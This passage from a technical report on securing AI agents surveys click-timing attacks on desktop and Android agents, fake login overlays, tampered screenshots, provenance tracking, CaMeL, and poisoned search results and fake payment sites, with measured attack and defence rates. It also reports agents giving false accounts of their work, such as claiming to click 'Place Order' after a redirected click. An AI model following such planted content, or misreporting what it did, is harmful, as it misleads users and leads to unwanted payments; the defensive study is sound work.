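Another check at 4.16 seconds would reduce the gap to 20 milliseconds. But if the check uses a screenshot that takes 50 milliseconds to capture, its information is already slightly old when the comparison finishes. Repeating the check can't eliminate the gap, because the check and the click are separate operations and another program can run between them.

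### The desktop timing study

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) tests such a check on an Ubuntu desktop. In ten ordinary tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between observing the screen and acting averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

The attacker in the study already runs a program in the user's session, without administrator rights, but can't alter the agent or its connection to the model. This attacker is much stronger than one who can only post a review. On X11, the window system used in these tests, such a program can usually send its own clicks, and endpoint software can look for the hostile process. The study is therefore better evidence of how well the check works than of how likely the attack is.

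Xu tried three variants, each of which changed the screen one second after the screenshot. In the first, a new window appeared as a corner banner, a warning dialog or a full-screen overlay. In the second, a window the attacker had prepared and hidden came to the front and covered a shop's "Place Order" button. In the third, a transparent layer inside the web page became active, caught the click and sent the order form to the attacker's address.

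The defence takes a new screenshot just before the click and makes three comparisons:

- It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click point with the same square in the first screenshot. The measure is structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, and a score below 0.92 cancels the click.
- It measures how much of the rest of the screen has changed and cancels the click if the share exceeds 0.2%.
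- It compares the lists of open windows and cancels the click if a new window has a word such as "security" or "alert" in its title.

Together these add less than 0.1 seconds. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 were as follows.

| What appears during the gap | Clicks redirected without the defence | Attacks stopped with it | Comparison that caught them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner banner | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen |
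| Warning dialog | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Rest of the screen |
| Full-screen window | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Click area in 30, rest of the screen in 15 |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | Click area |
| Transparent layer in the web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45, by chance | None reliably |

The raised window redirected 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's. Both models tended to click slightly lower than Claude, and the attacker's window was positioned for Claude, so Xu doesn't take these results as evidence that either model resists the attack. An attacker who had studied either model could move the window to match where it clicks.

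The defence missed the transparent layer because the layer changed no pixels and, as part of the web page, didn't appear in the list of windows. Comparing window lists also missed the raised window, which had been listed from the start. Only the comparison around the click point detected that window. The similarity score averaged 0.540 but reached 0.89 in some trials, just below the 0.92 cut-off. Xu accepts that a window identical to the original button would escape all three comparisons.

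Xu suggests adding a fingerprint of the page's structure but leaves this to later work. A more direct check would use a standard browser function to find which element will receive a click at the planned coordinates. The function should return the transparent layer instead of the button. If an attacker changed only the form's destination, the right button would still be on top, so the software should compare the destination too.

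### Checks inside the browser

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied the same problem on web pages. They ran ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five live sites, including eBay and Amazon, and every agent failed on at least one kind of change.

Seven of the agents clicked the wrong thing when the page layout changed. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use did not, because they act on page elements, so a click either goes to the same element or fails. But these three still failed when the element stayed in place and the information around it changed. In one case, an agent had permission to buy a ticket for up to $600. The price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was working, and the agent bought it anyway. A record of the target therefore needs to include any price, quantity or account number that the decision depends on.

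Their defence uses the browser's own notification functions to log changes to the page's structure, text, important attributes and element sizes while the model is working. Just before the action, the software checks the log and cancels the action if it contains any changes. On a sample agent from OpenAI, all 14 cases produced failures without the defence, and none did in ten runs each with it. A standing instruction to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

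About 0.13 seconds remained between the final check and the click. Jiang and colleagues estimate an attacker's chance of hitting such a gap with a simple model. Suppose the final check falls at a random moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds after the observation, with every moment equally likely, and the remaining gap lasts $w$ seconds. If $w$ is shorter than $b - a$, an attacker who picks one moment to change the page succeeds with a probability of at most

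$$p_{\max} = \frac{w}{b-a}.$$

If the time of the check varied by one second, an attacker would have at most an 8% chance of hitting the 80-millisecond gap described above. If it varied by less than 80 milliseconds, a well-prepared attacker could succeed every time. A short random pause before the final check would make its timing harder to guess, but a pause after the check would only lengthen the gap.

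Jiang and colleagues then attacked their own defence 1,000 times with a fixed delay and 1,000 times with a random one. They succeeded twice with the fixed delay and three times with the random one. The formula gives a maximum success rate of 2.6% for their timings, roughly ten times the observed rate, and they acknowledge that real delays don't fit its assumptions.

These low rates may overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker had to guess when the click would come. In *Visual Adversaries in AI Agent Web Navigation*, Rahman, Mehetre and colleagues built a button that moves away as soon as the mouse pointer reaches it. A hostile page could respond to the pointer in the same way by putting a different element under it after the final check, without having to guess the timing. The stress test didn't try this.

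### Whether any platform can close the gap

To close the gap, the operating system or browser must check the target and deliver the click as a single operation. The agent's software would submit the click with the identity of the intended window and element, and the system would block the click if it would land anywhere else.

Jiang and colleagues propose two versions for browsers. One would briefly freeze a small part of the page while the click goes through. The other would let the software attach conditions to a click, such as the element's identity and position, and receive an error if they no longer hold. The researchers say the web platform currently offers neither.

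On Android, even agents that select an element by its identity may act only on its position. AppAgent and Droidrun, two of the agents Qian and colleagues tested, pick their target from a structured description of the screen but then tap the coordinates of its centre.

Existing platforms offer part of what is needed. Android's accessibility interface lets an authorised app click a particular element without giving coordinates, and Windows offers something similar through UI Automation. Such a click shouldn't land in another app that has just come to the front, but it would still go through if the price beside the button had changed. Some apps also don't expose their elements to these interfaces. No mainstream platform seems to offer a general click that takes effect only if the window, the element and the relevant values are all unchanged.

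Operating systems can protect their own controls. In Xu's tests, the attacker couldn't cover the icons in Ubuntu's dock, because the system always draws the dock above ordinary windows. Buttons inside ordinary apps don't have that protection.

### Fake login screens

Checking for changes between observation and action doesn't help if the screen was false from the start. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on five Android agents. The user asks the agent to log in to the messaging app WeChat and supplies the password. A malicious app with access to Android's accessibility service detects when WeChat opens and covers it with a copy of the login screen within 50 milliseconds. All five agents tried to enter the password in the copy in all 20 trials.

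The fake screen is present both when the agent takes its screenshot and when it types, so the two records match. The second half of step 3 detects it, because the task requires WeChat but the screen in front belongs to another app. Zhang, Xie and colleagues recommend keeping a list of expected apps for each task and comparing the front screen before and after each action, but they report no test of either measure. As with Action Rebinding, the surrounding software, rather than the agent, should enforce the list.

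This check can also miss attacks. If the attacker draws the fake login as an overlay, Android can still report WeChat as the app in front, so the software also needs to know which app owns each visible window. A fake login page in the right browser would also pass unless the software checks the site's address. Zhang, Xie and colleagues point out that Android gives third-party agents no trusted sign that a screen is genuine, and suggest that platforms could add cryptographic signatures to important interface elements.

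Users can reduce the risk by not putting passwords in the task. A password manager that releases each password only to the app or site registered for it makes the same identity check without relying on what the screen looks like.

### Tampered screenshot files

An attacker can also alter the screenshot after the phone captures it. Four of the five agents in the same study save each screenshot in the phone's shared storage and then copy it to the computer that runs the agent. Each file has a predictable name and stays there for 50 to 500 milliseconds. A malicious app with storage permission can check for the file every 5 to 10 milliseconds and change the image before the agent copies it.

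The attack worked in 19 or 20 of 20 trials on each of the four agents. A trial counted as a success if the model read the planted text or recognised a planted icon, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would go on to do something harmful. The fifth agent, MobA, streams the image directly to the computer, so the attacker had no file to alter.

Direct streaming is therefore a good fix for this attack, though it doesn't protect against false content on the screen itself. A buyer can test for the weakness by looking for screenshot files in the phone's shared storage while the agent runs. Zhang, Xie and colleagues also suggest comparing several screenshots taken in quick succession, but an attacker who made the same change to every file would pass that test. If a product can't avoid using files, it could compare each one with a streamed copy. The check before each click should also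 use a streamed copy. Otherwise, the attacker can alter both the screenshot the agent uses to choose the click and the one used to check it.

### Recognising dangerous clicks

*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a form of click verification that compares a small image of the click target and the agent's stated reasoning each with stored examples of permitted and forbidden actions. It doesn't compare two moments. In the basic design, the software blocks the click if either the image or the reasoning resembles a forbidden example.

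They tested it on 260 screenshots from 26 professional applications, simulating one correct click and three wrong ones on each. The best version blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones. A separate test used 20 scenarios in which harmless and dangerous actions had identical grey buttons. The text comparison caught all of the dangerous actions, while the image comparison caught none.

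The text comparison would probably do much worse against environmental deception, because a deceived agent gives innocent reasons, such as reading a review in the "Read More" case. The image comparison would have to recognise the purchase button as forbidden, but an agent that sometimes shops for its user needs to press it. Comparing the element with the stated label avoids this problem.

The method takes about 14 milliseconds per click on a data-centre graphics processor, which is fast enough to run just before the action. It needs a fresh screenshot to catch late changes, and stored examples that suit the workplace. When Liu and colleagues used text examples from one benchmark to judge instructions from another, the classifier wrongly flagged every harmless instruction.

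### Animations, advertisements and reloads

Many pages change while the model works, as advertisements refresh, banners rotate and prices update. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes can cause their check to pause the agent unnecessarily, but they don't report how often. If a price updates every few seconds, an agent that needs 5 to 15 seconds to think might never be allowed to act. The paper's main score wouldn't reflect this because it counts only wrong actions, so an agent that never clicked would get a perfect score.

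Xu reports no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as about 10%. In the tests of the transparent layer, an ordinary browser animation set off the defence once in 45 trials. If that happened at the same rate in normal use, a 30-step task would have about an even chance of at least one false stop. Liu and colleagues' best version blocked 11.2% of correct clicks, which would be much more disruptive. A task with 20 clicks would have about a 90% chance of at least one false stop, assuming the errors are independent.

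Narrower comparisons should reduce these alarms. An animation changes pixels but usually not the target's label or the element that will receive the click. The software can ignore an advertisement elsewhere on the page unless it covers or moves the target. A reload is harder to handle because it can replace every element with a new one that looks the same. Matching the new button to the old one by label and position would avoid some alarms, but prices may also have changed, so it is safer for the agent to observe the page again before a purchase.

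Jiang and colleagues include a login code that expires while the model is processing, and an agent that keeps retrying can get stuck or locked out. Limiting the agent to two or three attempts before the user takes over would prevent this. It would also stop a hostile page from making the agent retry indefinitely by constantly changing.

A mismatch is a good reason to cancel a click but weak evidence of an attack. A security team should pay more attention if another app comes to the front during the gap, or if the label and identifier the agent gave belong to different elements.

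### Checking the result

An agent's own account is poor evidence of what happened. In Xu's tests, Claude consistently reported that it had clicked "Place Order" when the click had gone to the attacker's window. Rahman and colleagues saw an agent built on GPT-4 sometimes invent the contents of a page it had failed to reach, but they give no trial counts.

The software should therefore check the result itself. Before the click, it can record the expected result, such as more text appearing on the same product page. Afterwards, it can check the page's address, which app is in the foreground and what is in the basket. If a click on "Read More" produces an order confirmation, the software can detect the error without using a model.

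Less predictable results are harder to check with fixed rules. Jiang and colleagues suggest having a second model judge whether the outcome fits the intended step. They warn that its answer can vary between runs and that each step needs another observation and another model call. A check after the click can't prevent the first wrong payment, but it can stop the agent from continuing and may give the user time to cancel an order before it ships.

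## Track where each piece of data came from

An agent can press the right button and still send a file to the wrong person. The checks before a click confirm which element will be clicked, but they don't show where the agent got the address it typed into the form. Data flow tracking shows this by attaching a provenance label to each piece of data and carrying the label through every later step that uses the data. Researchers often call this information-flow control, and call data with an untrusted label tainted.

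### One email, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Alice's latest email and send her the sales report. The newest message is from a stranger, and its body contains a fake email record with Alice's name and an address the stranger controls.

1. The mail tool returns the message in separate fields. The software around the model labels the sender field, which the mail service filled in, as trusted and the stranger's text in the body as untrusted.
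2. The model reads the body, takes the counterfeit record for a real email and returns the stranger's address as Alice's. The software gives this address the same label as the body, because the model got it from there.
3. The agent asks to send the report to that address.
4. Before the call runs, ordinary code checks the address's label against a rule that no file may go to an untrusted address. The software blocks the call or asks the user.

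The forgery fools the model at step 2 but makes no difference at step 4, because the stranger can't edit the label.

Suppose the software fails to copy the label at step 2. The model returns text without a label, and the software treats it as the agent's own work and therefore as trusted. The rule then lets the report go to the stranger. A log of the check would show nothing wrong, because the mail tool labelled the body correctly and the rule ran as intended.

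A rule that accepted only addresses from named sources, such as the user's request or contact list, would fail more safely.

| Address the agent wants to use | Rule that refuses untrusted labels | Rule that accepts only named sources |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's address, from the contact list | Sends | Sends |
| The stranger's address, from the sender field | Sends | Refuses |
| The false address from the body, with its label | Refuses | Refuses |
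| The false address after its label is lost | Sends | Refuses |

Marking data as "trusted" isn't enough by itself. When a stranger sends an email, the mail service fills in the sender field, but the field holds the stranger's own address. The stricter rule will also refuse some legitimate requests, such as a reply to a new customer.

Systems differ in how they treat data without a label. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an experimental feature of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, that treats a tool with no label as trusted and public. *APPA*, a system by Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), treats the origin of unlabelled data as unknown, and a check that depends on the origin fails until an approved process establishes it. A buyer can check whether a system loses labels by putting a made-up address in an email body, having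 the agent extract it, and inspecting the label on the result.

### How labels combine

Many systems also record who may read each piece of data. Kravchenko and colleagues write a label as $L = (R, t)$, where $R$ is the set of permitted readers and $t$ is the level of trust. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

$$(R, t) \wedge (R', t') = (R \cap R', \min(t, t')).$$

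When an agent combines data from two sources, only people who could read both may read the result, and the result is only as trusted as the less trusted source. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker, in which an agent answers Alex's email. One message, which Alex and Priya can read, contains unpublished sales figures. Another comes from Marco. A reply based on both may go only to Alex, so the software stops the agent from sending it to Marco without approval.

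The list of readers could also protect the sales report after the address had lost its label, since the stranger isn't on the list, but only if the rule always checks the list. Microsoft's sample rule for posting to a chat channel allows the message immediately if the agent's context counts as trusted, and checks the list only if it doesn't. That lets users share their own files freely, but one wrong integrity label can disable both protections.

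### Why one message can taint a whole run

Step 2 of the email example assumed that the software could trace the address to the text that produced it. An ordinary agent can't do this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a model processes its context as one stream that may combine several sources, so the safe assumption is that everything in the context influenced the answer.

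Microsoft's prototype for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent, keeps one label for the whole context and updates it after every tool reply. Once the agent has read a stranger's message, its later calls count as untrusted, even a call to send a file to an address that the user typed. Microsoft acknowledges the same problem in its Agent Framework, where an untrusted item taints the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly removes it.

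A single label can also cover data from different sources in one tool reply. Microsoft's sample code for reading a GitHub issue puts the title, body and author under one untrusted label, even though GitHub supplies the author's name. This is cautious, but a rule that accepts commands only from maintainers can't use the author's name, because it has the same label as text that might contain a forgery. Microsoft describes finer labels within structured replies as future work.

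### Dual-LLM designs and CaMeL

An agent can avoid tainting its whole context by using two models. In the dual-LLM design, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a main model reads the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but can't call any tools. It puts its answers into variables, which the main model refers to by name without seeing their contents. In the email example, the main model would ask for Alice's address, receive a variable and pass it to the tool that sends the report.

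As with a fixed plan, the stranger can't change which tools the agent calls but can still choose the address inside the variable, and the main model will pass it on without seeing it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds data flow tracking to this design. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planning model writes the steps of the task as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores every value with a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before each call, a policy checks the tool, its input values and their records, then allows or denies the call.

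Writing the whole program in advance makes the agent less flexible. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL succeeds less often because its planner can't see results and then write further steps. A person searching for a flight would normally look at the options before deciding what to do next.

### CaMeL's results against agent data injection

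Choi and colleagues tested three versions of CaMeL with their 108 agent data injection attacks, using GPT-5.2. They extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer as well as its tool calls.

| Version | What it does | Attack success rate | Successful attacks, of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% | 53 |
| CaMeL without policies | Separates the two models | 25.0% | 27 |
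| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks data and applies policies | 23.1% | 25 |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0% | 0 |

Separating the models roughly halved the attacks' success rate. The remaining attacks worked because the quarantined model misread the forged data and returned the attacker's values.

Normal tracking stopped only two more attacks, but the software had a bug. Choi and colleagues found that the label disappeared when the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool reply, as in the email example, and they reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well correct tracking would work in normal mode.

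Strict mode also tracks indirect influence. Suppose the program sends one file if an email mentions an invoice and another file if it doesn't. No text from the email enters the call, but the email determines which file is sent, so strict mode treats the choice as tainted. Strict mode stopped all 108 attacks, although with a sample of that size, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

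This protection reduced benign utility from 86.5% to 36.5%, or from 83 of the 96 ordinary tasks to 35. Many useful tasks, such as paying the amount on an invoice, require outside data to affect what the agent does, and these are hard to distinguish from attacks under a strict policy.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. In its tests on other attacks, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of them but completed only 31.0% of legitimate tasks, and each run took 26.6 seconds, about six times as long as with the paper's own system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. The models, policies and strictness all affect the score, so a utility figure from a different configuration isn't a reliable guide for a buyer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects CaMeL to lose less performance as models get better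 at planning and writing code. That should reduce failures from badly written plans, but not from tasks that the policy forbids.

### Random field names and identifiers

A simpler defence is to make trusted data hard to imitate, as ChatGPT Atlas's random identifiers did in the borrowed-button attack. Choi and colleagues also tested this idea on tool replies. They added a random six-character code to each field name and told the model to trust only fields with the right code.

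They first tried it on the six models that answered questions about tool replies and web pages. They also tested sanitization, which strips quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text before the model reads it. The table gives the range across the six models.

| Defence | Attack success, JSON | Correct answers without an attack, JSON | Attack success, web | Correct answers without an attack, web |
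|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% to 43.3% | 81.2% to 84.8% | 33.3% to 100.0% | 97.8% to 100.0% |
| Random codes, no guess by the attacker | 0.0% to 3.0% | 74.1% to 83.9% | 0.0% | 97.8% to 100.0% |
| Random codes, correct guess | 0.0% to 3.0% | 74.1% to 83.9% | 60.0% to 100.0% | 97.8% to 100.0% |
| Sanitization | 0.0% to 3.0% | 67.9% to 72.3% | 0.0% to 26.7% | 67.2% to 80.6% |

On web pages, attacks succeeded 60.0% to 100.0% of the time when the attacker guessed the identifiers correctly, so the protection depended almost entirely on keeping them secret. A lucky guess is very unlikely because six lower-case letters or digits allow $36^6$ combinations, about 2.2 billion. A leak is more plausible, for example if a product reuses identifiers between visits or puts them where the page's own code can read them. A tester can load the same page several times and check for both problems.

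Choi and colleagues then added random field names to the working GPT-5.2 agent. The attack success rate fell from 49.1% to 28.7%, and benign utility fell only slightly, to 83.3%. These figures come from the simulated office, bank and travel tasks, so they don't measure how secure Atlas is. The result is close to Progent's. Progent restricts the values in each tool call, but random names don't require anyone to write policies.

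The attacks that still worked mostly added a fake item to a list. For example, an attacker can put a counterfeit transaction in the description of a real one. If the user asks for the total spent, the model adds up everything that looks like a transaction, including the fake one, even though it has the wrong code. The defence works better when the model has to find one particular field, because it can look for the right name. Ordinary code would be safer for calculating totals and counts, since a parser treats the counterfeit transaction as part of a description.

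Random names also can't protect plain text or Markdown, the light formatting many tools use for documents and comments, because those formats have no names to randomize.

### What sanitization removes

Because language models accept so many substitutes for the real punctuation, the sanitizer has to remove a wide range of characters. Choi and colleagues found that this also damaged web addresses, file paths and other legitimate text the model needed. With the sanitizer on and no attack under way, models that had answered nearly every web question correctly got between a fifth and a third wrong.

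With sanitization, the attack still succeeded up to 26.7% of the time on web pages, so sanitization was less reliable there than secret identifiers. It also did more harm to ordinary work. It may still suit fields with a narrow purpose, such as a person's name, which rarely needs the braces or square brackets that a bug report often needs.

### Systems that recover some of the lost utility

Several newer systems try to let the agent continue after a rule blocks it. In *APPA*, the agent can open a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted content. The copy can return only an answer in a fixed form, such as "urgent" or "not urgent", and the main agent keeps its clean label. An authority that the organisation has registered can also approve one exact call without loosening the rules for later calls.

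Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive values in a tool call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups it with CaMeL among defences based on provenance. ESC-CR, the system in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026), tries to produce a new action after it rejects one. GAAP, by Stanley and colleagues, tracks individual items of private data, such as a passport number. It asks the user before sharing an item with a new party and remembers the answer.

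| System | Ordinary work completed | Result against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| APPA | 64.2% to 91% | No successful attack in 1,320 protected runs |
| Agent-Sentry | 89% to 99.8%, depending on configuration | Blocked 94.4% to 97% |
| ESC-CR | 88 of 120 tasks | No successful attack in 2,240 runs |
| GAAP | Success rate lower by up to 10% | Blocked all tested disclosures of private data |

These results look much better than CaMeL's 36.5%, but they come from different tasks and attacks, and none of them measures agent data injection. The Agent-Sentry figures come from the paper's own benchmark, and *APPA* comes from a vendor, Archestra, which also designed one of its two sets of tests. In the ESC-CR tests, an agent with no defence completed only 9 of the 120 ordinary tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the system's score would carry over to a better agent.

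GAAP protects only confidentiality. It would probably ask the user before the sales report went to an unfamiliar address, but it wouldn't correct a false price or a forged maintainer name, because neither involves sharing private data. APPA has a related gap, since the temporary copy can still choose a false answer from the permitted ones. Kravchenko and colleagues leave it to the organisation to decide whether to trust that answer.

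### Removing content before the model reads it

GitHub already uses provenance in its agentic workflows, which run agents on software projects. An integrity filter between the agent and the site checks who wrote each issue, comment or pull request, and removes anything below a chosen level of trust before the model sees it. Content from project owners, members and collaborators counts as approved, while content from outside contributors ranks lower. By default, the filter admits only approved content in public projects and is off in private ones.

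This should stop the forged maintainer comment described earlier. The filter takes the author from GitHub's own records, so it attributes the comment to an outside account, whatever names appear in the text. But the filter also removes honest bug reports from outsiders. A project that wants an agent to sort those reports has to lower the level, and the forged comment can then get through again.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that an item's trust depends on its author and any later endorsement. A maintainer can approve an outsider's report by adding a designated label or, if the project has enabled it, by giving a thumbs-up. I would leave the thumbs-up option off, because people use it to thank someone or agree with a complaint without checking whether the text is safe for an agent.

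A similar approach works on web pages. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces comments, reviews and advertisements with placeholders before the agent reads the page, so a forged button in a review never reaches the model. But an agent that sees only a placeholder can't summarise the reviews, which is what the user asked for in the borrowed-button attack.

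### Signed messages, documents and screens

All these labels depend on someone outside the model supplying reliable information about where the data came from. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for exchanging requests and replies. Metere (2026) points out in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that MCP doesn't establish which tool servers an agent should trust. Metere, who works for a company that makes an agent, proposes an extension that would admit only servers with verified credentials.

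MCP lets a server describe its tools, such as by marking them as read-only or as reaching outside sources. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls these descriptions hints and warns that a dishonest server can lie in them. GitHub and OpenAI have co-written a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations, which was still a draft in March 2026. Microsoft has added its own labels to MCP's general metadata fields. GitHub's MCP server can optionally return these labels, and Copilot CLI has experimental support for them.

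Cryptographic signatures would make it harder to fake where data came from. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing each MCP message and tool definition so that the recipient can verify the sender and detect changes. Its August revision was still an Internet-Draft, a working text that anyone can submit to the internet's main standards body. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an open-source system that checks policies inside protected hardware and signs a record of each tool call. It cautions that the signature doesn't show whether the policy was good, and that researchers with physical access to such machines have extracted the keys using a device costing less than $1,000.

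To stop agent data injection, a signed reply has to show who could write each field, and the agent's software has to keep that information after the model reads the reply. Signing the reply as a whole isn't enough. If GitHub signed a list of comments, the signature would be valid even if one comment contained a forged record, because GitHub did send that text.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation or code changes from a verified maintainer could justify looser restrictions on an agent. Email has a limited form of this in DKIM, a signature that links a message to the domain that sent it. DKIM can expose a message with a forged sender address at a company's domain, but it doesn't identify who wrote the message.

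For screens, useful proof of origin would come from the operating system, which records which app owns each window. Zhang, Xie and colleagues have only proposed signatures on important interface elements. *AOHP* (2026) describes an Android-based research platform that gives agents structured descriptions of the screen and tracks private data through copying and other changes. This tracking controls what leaves the phone, not false data coming in, such as a fake login screen. The platform could in principle label each screen element with the app that drew it.

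| Source of provenance | Available in some form in 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on tool replies | Optional in GitHub's MCP server, experimental in Microsoft's tools | A common MCP format for trust labels |
| Author of project content | GitHub's integrity filter | Looser rules for signed changes from maintainers |
| Signed tool messages | Open-source records of tool calls | Signatures on every MCP message |
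| Origin of a screen element | Window ownership known to the operating system, research platforms such as AOHP | Signatures that an agent can verify |

### When to block and when to alert

A system can respond to a provenance violation without stopping the agent. Microsoft's policy engine can allow a call, deny it or ask the user, and a team can also let the call proceed and log the violation for review. Blocking makes most sense when an action is hard to undo and the rule for it is simple, such as a rule that files can be sent only to known addresses. If an agent has used a stranger's text in a draft that its user will read, an alert is usually enough.

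Alerts can also use methods too uncertain for blocking. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for signs that information from a source reached a later action. On the paper's own benchmark, 92.1% of NeuroTaint's alerts were correct, and it found 93.5% of the real flows. The corresponding figures for FIDES, the Microsoft system behind the Agent Framework feature, were 50.5% and 54.0%. The two systems performed about equally on two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions rather than the movement of data.

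Most of NeuroTaint's misses were of information that the model had reworded or carried into a later session. Its false alarms often involved a source and an action related only by topic. Even a correctly flagged action may be harmless, because users sometimes want an agent to act on outside data, such as by booking a table at a restaurant named in a friend's email.

A reviewer can handle these alerts faster if each one shows the value, the field it came from and who could have written it. GitHub's filter similarly logs the author, the tool and the reason for every item it removes. Teams can download only the runs with removals, which also helps them find legitimate content that the filter wrongly blocked.

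### A correct label on a false statement

In a test for *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), a user asked an agent to book a hotel. An attacker had added a recommendation for a different hotel to the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the recommendation, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack. The paper attributes this result to the scoring method, because its own policy allows the agent to show public reviews to the user.

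The tracking system handled the review according to its rules, but a provenance label can show only that the recommendation came from a public review, not whether the hotel it recommends is any good. A signature has the same limit. A message from a supplier's real mailbox can pass every check of its origin and still contain the wrong account number, because someone mistyped it or a thief took over the mailbox. The agent can then pay the wrong person.

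## Test what a page or tool claims against an independent source

The software has to check the account number itself to catch a false one sent from a supplier's hacked mailbox. The same applies to a documentation page that lists a made-up fee, a copy of a well-known service, planted search results, and a tool that returns wrong figures.

Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, points out that a claim's wording generally doesn't show whether it is true. A ticket seller's promise to refund 90% of the price after three days reads the same whether the seller is honest or lying. A detector therefore has to look for evidence elsewhere, as human fact-checkers do.

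### A fake licence fee and a copied website

The security vendor Zscaler found two such schemes on the open web. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that posed as documentation for a Python library. The site claimed that a certain error meant the developer lacked a licence key, and it offered one for $3. The attacker had filled the page with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches for the library. Hidden text and metadata repeated the demand to agents, but human visitors could also see the payment options. A search for hidden text would find the hidden demand but would not show that the fee was false.

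Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox on 26 models. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so some of the other 22 might pay on another attempt.

The other site copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Zscaler asked the models which sites were trustworthy. GPT-5.4 rated the fake as legitimate when given it with other web pages but not the official site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same when given only the fake. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when also given the official site.

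Zscaler's page has no date, but OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry dated 3 July, covers the findings. Its AI-generated summary mentions financial losses, but Zscaler's report doesn't identify a victim. Zscaler found payments to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet, but they were larger than the amounts the site asked for, and Zscaler suggests they came from earlier attacks.

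### POTEMKIN's threat model and false search results

In the POTEMKIN experiments of April 2026, agents had no reliable reference at all. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, built software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the replies. Their attacker can influence what tools return, for example by planting pages in search results, but can't see or change the agent's instructions, internal state or model. If $\mathcal{A}(q, e)$ is the agent's response to question $q$ in environment $e$, the attacker looks for a change $\tau$ to the environment such that

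$$\mathcal{A}(q, \tau(e)) \neq \mathcal{A}(q, e).$$

The agent can look for inconsistencies or say that it is unsure, but it has no other source to consult.

The researchers ran about 11,000 tasks on five agents, using two families of attack. In the family that plants false beliefs, the agents judged claims from a fact-checking collection, and the attacker poisoned one, three or five of the ten search results. Among runs in which the agent reached a verdict, one poisoned result raised the share of wrong verdicts from 7.9% to 40.2%, so an attacker doesn't need to poison a majority of the results. The share was 55.8% with three poisoned results and 57.9% with five.

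Plain, news-style text misled the agents most often (54.8%), ahead of formal academic prose (42.4%) and rumour (36.9%). Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious (14.5% compared with 6.8%). Those percentages are consistent with roughly ten errors compared with five, so they are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Structural traps

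The other family of attacks wastes the agent's effort. The agents had to review the literature on a topic with at most ten tool calls. The researchers copied a real citation network of 9,878 papers and added fake papers that cite one another in a loop, so an agent that follows the references comes back to where it started. The attack can work even if the agent doubts what the papers say.

Agents entered a trap in 59.1% of runs. Those that did, apart from Llama-3, spent 44.8% to 72.8% of their retrieval steps on fake papers. The paper's abstract describes infinite loops, but agents revisited fake papers two or more times in only 0.9% of runs. More often, they completed one loop and ran out of steps, or trusted a fake paper without looping.

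The table includes five newer models that Zhan and colleagues tested in a smaller follow-up, with 100 scenarios per model for each kind of attack.

| Model | Wrong verdicts, 5 of 10 results poisoned | Runs that entered a trap | Trap entry among runs that opened a paper and followed references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 58.0% | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% | 50.9% |
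| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% | 87.5% (7 of 8) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | Not reported |
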